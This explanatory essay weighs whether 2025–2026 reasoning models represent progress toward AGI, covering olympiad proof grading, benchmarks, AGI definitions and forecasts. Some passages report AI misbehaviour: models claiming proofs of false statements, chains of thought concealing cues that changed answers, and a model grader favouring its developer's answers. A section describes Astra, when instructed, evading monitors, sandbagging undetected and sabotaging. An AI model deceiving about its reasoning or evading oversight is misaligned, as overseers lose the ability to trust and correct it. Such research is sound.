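By 2026, the leading models could solve almost the whole US math olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the team behind MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on that year's exam. No model available before the 2025 exam had reached 5% on the 2025 problems. A jury of three models marked the 2026 proofs, and people then reviewed every proof. The jury's marks were close to the final ones, but individual judges were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review.

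This was a great improvement on 2025, when Petrov and colleagues tested models as graders. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9. The newer o4-mini was more accurate but favoured answers from OpenAI's models.

Better graders also made it practical to train on proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's RL. Moshkov and colleagues, at Nvidia, used RL with models as judges to improve a model's proofs, then entered the resulting system in the 2026 IMO. For each problem, the system wrote 384 proofs in the first round and graded each one 16 times. If no proof got a perfect grade all 16 times, the system revised the best ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

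The official graders gave Nvidia's system 30 points, one above the threshold for gold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that marked the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit to the same two failed proofs. Agreement among several model judges is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, because the models may make the same mistakes.

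Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, announced perfect scores at the same olympiad. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, and that the investor Deedy Das got perfect scores from four other systems, including Kimi K3. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the olympiad's organisers graded the Huawei and Xiaohongshu entries, but AI agents built on Claude graded the systems in Das's test. His results deserve less confidence, given what happened with Nvidia's verifiers.

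Another group's *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a proof earned 7 points only if it was complete and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved the whole 2026 exam by this standard, both with its developer's coding agent and with the group's harness. None of the 18 runs by weaker models with those two kinds of harness solved the third problem.

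Models still find subtle errors hard to catch. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had 20 models mark the 48 resulting solutions. They measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance and gives more weight to large disagreements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts scored 0.76 with each other, higher than any model. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, so some disagreement is normal. The planted errors may be harder to spot than the ones models usually make, which could explain why the graders did better in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

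The leading models' weakness in writing proofs looked serious in March 2025, but it had largely disappeared from their olympiad results within about a year. Petrov and colleagues suggested at the time that methods such as GRPO might not be enough for work that requires detailed logical precision. Later systems show that RL can help a great deal once developers have a better way to judge the reasoning.

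Models have been slower to stop claiming success when they have failed. In one MathArena test, the team altered statements from the abstracts of recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised the statement as false or said that it couldn't prove it.

| Model | US olympiad 2026 | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
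| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but also claimed to prove most of the false statements. The test partly measures whether a model will contradict the user, since asking for a proof implies that one exists. But the result is still a more serious problem for general intelligence than losing track of a disc in a puzzle. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous, and a researcher can't leave a system to work alone if it presents a failed argument as a proof.

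### Whether models disclose what influenced them

A model may reach a correct answer in a different way than its convincing chain of thought describes. Chua and Evans (2025) tested this in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* by adding cues, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D," to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. If a model answered D only when the cue was present, the cue had probably changed its answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence. Repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

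The table gives the share of switched answers for which each model acknowledged the cue. The last column shows the best result from any standard model in the study.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside an option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
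| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Reasoning models acknowledged most of these influences much more often than standard models did. R1 acknowledged the professor's opinion in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. But R1 acknowledged the black square in only 25% of cases. When a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer gave the user's doubt as the reason.

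A few of the unacknowledged switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. Models changed their answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small changes in wording, compared with about 10–30% when Chua and Evans added a cue to the reasoning models' prompts. A rate of 1–5% is too low to explain why models acknowledged some cues much more often than others.

The researchers suspected that training explains why the reasoning models did better. Developers usually train standard models with reward models that rate the whole response, including any reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward model, and it preferred responses that hid the cue. R1's training mostly rewarded right answers, which put less pressure on its reasoning to look good. This evidence is indirect, but it supports OpenAI's decision not to train o1's chain of thought to comply with the company's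 policies.

Chua and Evans acknowledge that their experiment has limits. The cues are artificial, and whether a model mentions them is only one part of faithfulness. A model can also answer many MMLU questions without much reasoning, so its written steps may not affect the answer. On a long calculation, a model usually needs its earlier steps to get the later ones right, so those steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer.

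### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

That protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra has. On the day of its release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The decline held "across most output token lengths", according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

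OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could then deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in a code within ordinary text, and inferred that the model could probably evade the monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. The findings show that Astra can hide its reasoning when told to, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

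In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes. Changes in architecture could weaken it further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes each token. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

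An unfaithful chain of thought doesn't make a model less capable. A system could reach the highest of Google DeepMind's levels of AGI while giving false accounts of its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues would count this against the system to some extent, since their list of faculties includes a system's knowledge of its own thinking. The greater difficulty is measuring progress, because if a model can deliberately underperform on a test without detection, a low score doesn't show that it lacks an ability, and testers can't rely on its written reasoning to find out.

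## Do the milestones show progress toward general intelligence?

Reasoning models do more than the language models before them, but people disagree about whether these gains bring AGI closer. One way to find out is to score successive models against a fixed definition of AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. Their definition includes ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

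| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in under two and a half years, during which OpenAI released o1 and o3. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, the abilities that RL on long chains of thought should improve most, account for 13 of those points. Another 10 came from visual and auditory processing, where the gains are probably due more to training on images and sound. By this definition there was a lot of progress, but reasoning training explains only part of it.

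Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it loses whatever it works out in one conversation unless software saves the text and supplies it again. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Using a long context in place of memory, or a search engine in place of reliable recall, can make a system look more general than it is. The researchers argued that long contexts would not be enough for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Kimi K3 has since spent 48 hours designing a chip, so the workaround can support fairly long tasks, though the work did not change the model's parameters.

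*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total score because an average hides imbalances between abilities. How much this matters depends on the kind of average. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 because each scored zero for memory. That seems too harsh, since it would show no progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. In August 2026, the website for their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for Astra or any other 2026 model.

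### Did the models become more general?

A model's total score can also rise because it has become much better at a few things. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at generality separately, using a method from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, g, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40–60%.

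Krakauer applied the same analysis to 19 language models and five benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on that factor. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for those two, GPT-4 scored 58.

By this measure, language models are more uniform in their abilities than people are. But the figure is inflated because the models come from different years. Developers improve most abilities from one generation to the next, so old models do badly on everything and new ones do well. The models also learn from much of the same text, which could produce a common factor without any common mechanism. Krakauer acknowledges both problems and also compared models within shorter periods, using four benchmarks.

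| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The share fell when reasoning models arrived. A second factor seemed to separate tests that reward a long search for an answer from tests that reward broad recall. If so, reasoning training made models more specialised even as it raised their scores. This fits o1's results, which improved greatly in mathematics but very little on MMLU. But four models are far too few to confirm it, as Krakauer says. The best models were also close to full marks on some benchmarks by then, and when scores bunch near the top, small random differences can hide a real correlation.

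### Comparing a model with one person

The boldest positive case rests on what current models have already done rather than on a trend. In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, answer yes. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour alone and should judge machines the same way. They add that current models have already shown more than anyone demands of an individual person.

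Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which is not required because very few people achieve it. In this account, leading models meet the lower two.

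Some results since then may reach the highest level. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. As with OpenAI's manuscripts, mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the right one, in this case the Riemann Hypothesis. Because Alpoge and Claude worked together, it also isn't clear how much Claude could have done alone.

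Several philosophers criticised the commentary in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. In principle, a program could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous prewritten table, and nobody would call that program intelligent. He thinks behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we already know roughly what kind of thing produced it. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

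Maudlin's example shows that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence. It is weaker as an argument against current models, because they solve problems written after their training ended, which a table of stored replies could not do. He considers the table's impractical size irrelevant because his claim is about the concept of intelligence. His objection doesn't apply under Google DeepMind's levels, which don't depend on how a system works.

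Another commenter, Will Conner, thought general intelligence might require a system to form new goals and pursue them. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that answers only when asked could still be intelligent, a reply Conner found much too brief. OpenAI's charter is closer to Conner's view, since it requires AGI to be highly autonomous. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but accuse critics of a bias in favour of humans when they include tasks that need a body.

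In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that models often reach the same answers as people by different and less dependable means. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while models usually gave a confident rating. The models' behavior resembles GPT-5.4's attempts to prove false theorems.

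Their economic evidence is less convincing. They say that leading models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but both studies they cite for this claim are from 2023, before any of the models in question existed. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

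Chen and colleagues are persuasive about breadth, since no person could match the range of subjects on which a leading model performs at expert level. Their commentary's comparison of models with individual people is weakest on reliability. We credit a person with an ability partly because someone who has solved a problem once can usually solve it again, and can often say when a problem is too hard.

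### The first-step fallacy

Progress on a task may not be progress toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onward, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that it is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She cites Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

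The monkey does get closer to the moon by climbing a tree, but the tree ends, and climbing doesn't help with the rest of the journey. If the same is true of reasoning models, RL on long chains of thought will work well on exam-like problems but won't lead further.

Between 2024 and 2026, developers extended the method behind reasoning models from short mathematical answers to programming projects, web research, written proofs and work with many tools. Weaknesses that critics documented in o1-preview and its successors, such as difficulty writing proofs, shrank quickly. This progress is the best reply to the objection that early successes can lead to a dead end, because a dead end just beyond the first successes should have appeared by now.

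The reply has limits because developers mostly broadened their models by training them in more fields, and RL experiments have given little evidence that gains in one field spread to others on their own. Developers also improved the base models, added tools and spent far more on computing, so the results can't be credited to any one method. Progress could still stall on tasks that nobody knows how to score.

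Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, offers a theoretical reason to think language models differ from earlier dead ends. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the text's subject, whereas playing chess requires only knowledge of chess. In people, language and reasoning are separate enough that someone who loses language through brain damage can still do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such separation.

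Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived when machines began to master language, a view he and Peter Norvig published in 2023. He treats generality and ability as independent, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, o1 and R1 improved systems that were already general, so they weren't steps toward general intelligence.

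### Learning, world models and robustness

Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn leads to another criticism, that developers have used data and computing power to increase models' skill rather than their ability to learn. GPT-6 Astra's performance in ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence against this so far. On most levels, it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person. But it retained what it learned only until the run ended. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, therefore credits Astra with self-learning "for one session".

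Two other researchers made continual learning central to their criticism in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2025. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that a language model learns to predict what people would say rather than what will happen, and doesn't learn from its experience on the job. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, listed continual learning among the missing abilities and put AGI about a decade away. Training agents with tools addresses part of Sutton's complaint, because the model sees the consequences of its actions and training adjusts it in response. But his point about learning on the job still applies, because this learning ends when the developer releases the model.

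Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading. Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by comparing two equally good chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach that level and the other one year. Chollet would agree that they play equally well but would still call the faster learner more intelligent. More test results won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether "intelligence" refers to what a system can do or to how efficiently it learned to do it.

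A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its possible actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models lack an adequate one, and in September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. For nearly a decade, Gary Marcus has made the related argument that AI needs explicit symbols to represent objects and rules.

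Astra seems to build such representations during the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since the system was doing what he had said AI would need to do. It is also evidence against the view that a language model could never build such a representation. Marcus thought the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected the system to perform best where a program can check the result and to have many problems on open-ended tasks. The results affect LeCun's position less, because the games are small and follow fixed rules, unlike the physical world.

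### What a test measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a medical question that shows an X-ray and asks for a diagnosis is meant to test whether a model can read X-rays. If the model still answers correctly without the picture, it must be using other clues, such as the patient's age or the wording of the options. Its score may then be a poor measure of its ability to read X-rays, even if it is an accurate count of right answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which models stayed accurate on medical questions after key information was removed, but became unstable after small changes to the questions.

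Tests designed for people are especially prone to this problem. A person who passes a law exam has usually picked up many other skills along the way, such as listening to a client or noticing that a document is missing, so the exam doesn't need to test them. A model that passes the same exam may not have those skills.

Low scores can mislead too. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* describes the scoring of ARC-AGI-3, which squares a model's efficiency relative to people:

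score = (actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%, even though it solved the game. If it needs 20, it gets 25%. A score below 1% could therefore mean that a model understood nothing or that it understood slowly. ARC Prize's study of how the models played suggests that low-scoring models understood nothing, since models that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as people.

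In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, because any finite set of tasks reflects its makers' choices and a high score shows ability only on those tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by specifying abilities instead of fixed questions, so that testers can write new questions or rephrase old ones. But they still had to choose ten abilities and how to weight them, and they concede that other choices would be reasonable.

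Researchers have found patterns inside language models that match facts about the world. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports similar patterns in much simpler statistical models that nobody would call intelligent, so such a pattern is not by itself evidence of understanding.

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" creates a false impression of agreement about what researchers are trying to build, and they recommend more specific goals. Someone who accepts this can still call R1 a milestone in mathematical reasoning, but would have to stop calling it a milestone toward general intelligence.

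### Jagged ability

In 2025, Ethan Mollick suggested that o3 might count as "Jagged AGI" because its abilities were so uneven. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Karpathy making the same observation about language models, which he said can solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems". Even Brockman, in the same article, predicted that AGI would still be jagged.

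In November 2026, Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that it was "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as a system that matches the majority of human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs, so it is a much lower standard than the one in OpenAI's charter.

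His tests give a better idea of the remaining gaps than a score would:

- Fable turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. It found no public instructions, so it read the code of two existing apps, and the six games it wrote worked the first time.
- Asked to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about planned public works. It read the agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick thought the plan would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before Fable could try to run the business.
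- It rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was childish, and Fable noticed neither problem.
- It wrote an original economics paper on the fees for registering companies. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, with no comparable rise in later signs of business activity. Mollick rated the work above that of most second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything, and it had not preregistered the study as he asked.

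Fable had trouble judging what a reader would enjoy, when to stop and whether it had followed the instructions. These failures have little to do with knowledge or calculation, and most are hard for a program to score, so RL with verifiable rewards would probably help least with them. The evidence comes from one person with early access, who describes a handful of projects and doesn't say how many others he tried. He also notes that nobody has fully checked the economics paper.

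Judgment matters even more when a system has to run something for months. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The shop fell behind on its rent, granted leave too freely and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Newer models don't necessarily improve evenly. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using an older Claude model for most of his work.

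Uneven abilities don't rule out general intelligence, since people have them too. They matter because most valuable work combines many abilities, and the weakest can spoil the result. A 182-page paper, for example, may contain excellent statistics and still be unpublishable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part.

### Moving standards

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. Musser writes that researchers used to move the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as victory at chess or Go, to keep the two apart. He thinks AI companies are now trying to erase that boundary. Many people have also begun to use "AGI" for what the field's pioneers would have called superintelligence. The term originally referred to breadth, and human level was only one point on the way.

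Forrester says it avoided this problem by publishing its criteria in August 2025, thirteen months before it applied them to Astra. It concluded that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent". Setting criteria in advance is good practice, but Forrester's first stage of AGI only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" normally means.

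Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote the ten-ability definition, but when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The charge is only partly fair. The bet dates from the end of 2024, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra. But he has endorsed both standards, and some of the bet's tasks, such as making a Nobel-worthy discovery, are far beyond a well-educated adult.

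Huang's use of the term AGI has varied more. Earlier in 2026 he said AGI had already been achieved if it meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In September he did not define the term.

AGI Society also warns against blurring the standard by combining the achievements of several systems. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The result is therefore better evidence of where OpenAI's research is heading than of whether Astra was AGI.

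### Who gains from the label

Fletcher and Khan describe companies' definitions of AGI as "political instruments" that direct attention toward what each company already does well. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave the term a direct financial meaning. Huxiu traces how it changed:

- In 2019 Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to technology developed afterwards. The contract did not clearly define AGI.
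- In 2023 the companies added a financial test, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate profits of roughly $100 billion.
- In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured company.
- In April 2026 they removed the AGI conditions. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue sharing until 2030, whatever OpenAI declares.

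Until April 2026, Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute any claim of AGI, and OpenAI could have gained freedom by making one. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can also encourage delay and vagueness, because both companies have money at stake in the definition. The profit test made this worse, because a narrow product can earn enormous profits and a very capable system can lose money for years.

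Brockman made his statement about the AGI era a little over four months after the clause disappeared. Huxiu draws no conclusion about his motives, and the timing doesn't show that he was insincere. OpenAI's leaders also gave different assessments. In the same period, chief executive Sam Altman told Time that the company had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen put progress at 80%.

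Others have interests as well. Huang sells the chips on which these models run, and Forrester sells advice about them. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, has claimed in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Under the old terms, that would have limited Microsoft's rights. Marcus has staked much of his reputation on the weaknesses of language models. Readers can allow for these interests by giving more weight to people who name a standard and accept a result that goes against their own interest. ARC Prize did this when it declined to call Astra AGI, though the claim would have brought more attention to its test.

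### Surveys and forecasts

Most of the AI researchers surveyed for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was ambiguous, though the result is sometimes taken as a verdict on reasoning models. A respondent who took scaling to mean training larger models on more text could have given the same answer and still expected a great deal from RL. The survey also came before nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026.

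Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as a system that does better than the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

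In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker standard combines a conversation test, a commonsense test of what pronouns refer to, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and an old video game. The stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require a robot. But a system could meet the stronger Metaculus standard without doing any job as well as a professional.

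Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 2028 and 2050, although the forecasters are also different people. All these figures predate Astra's release. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But experts may have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and still be right that running a shop, or matching the best professionals in every office job, will take much longer.
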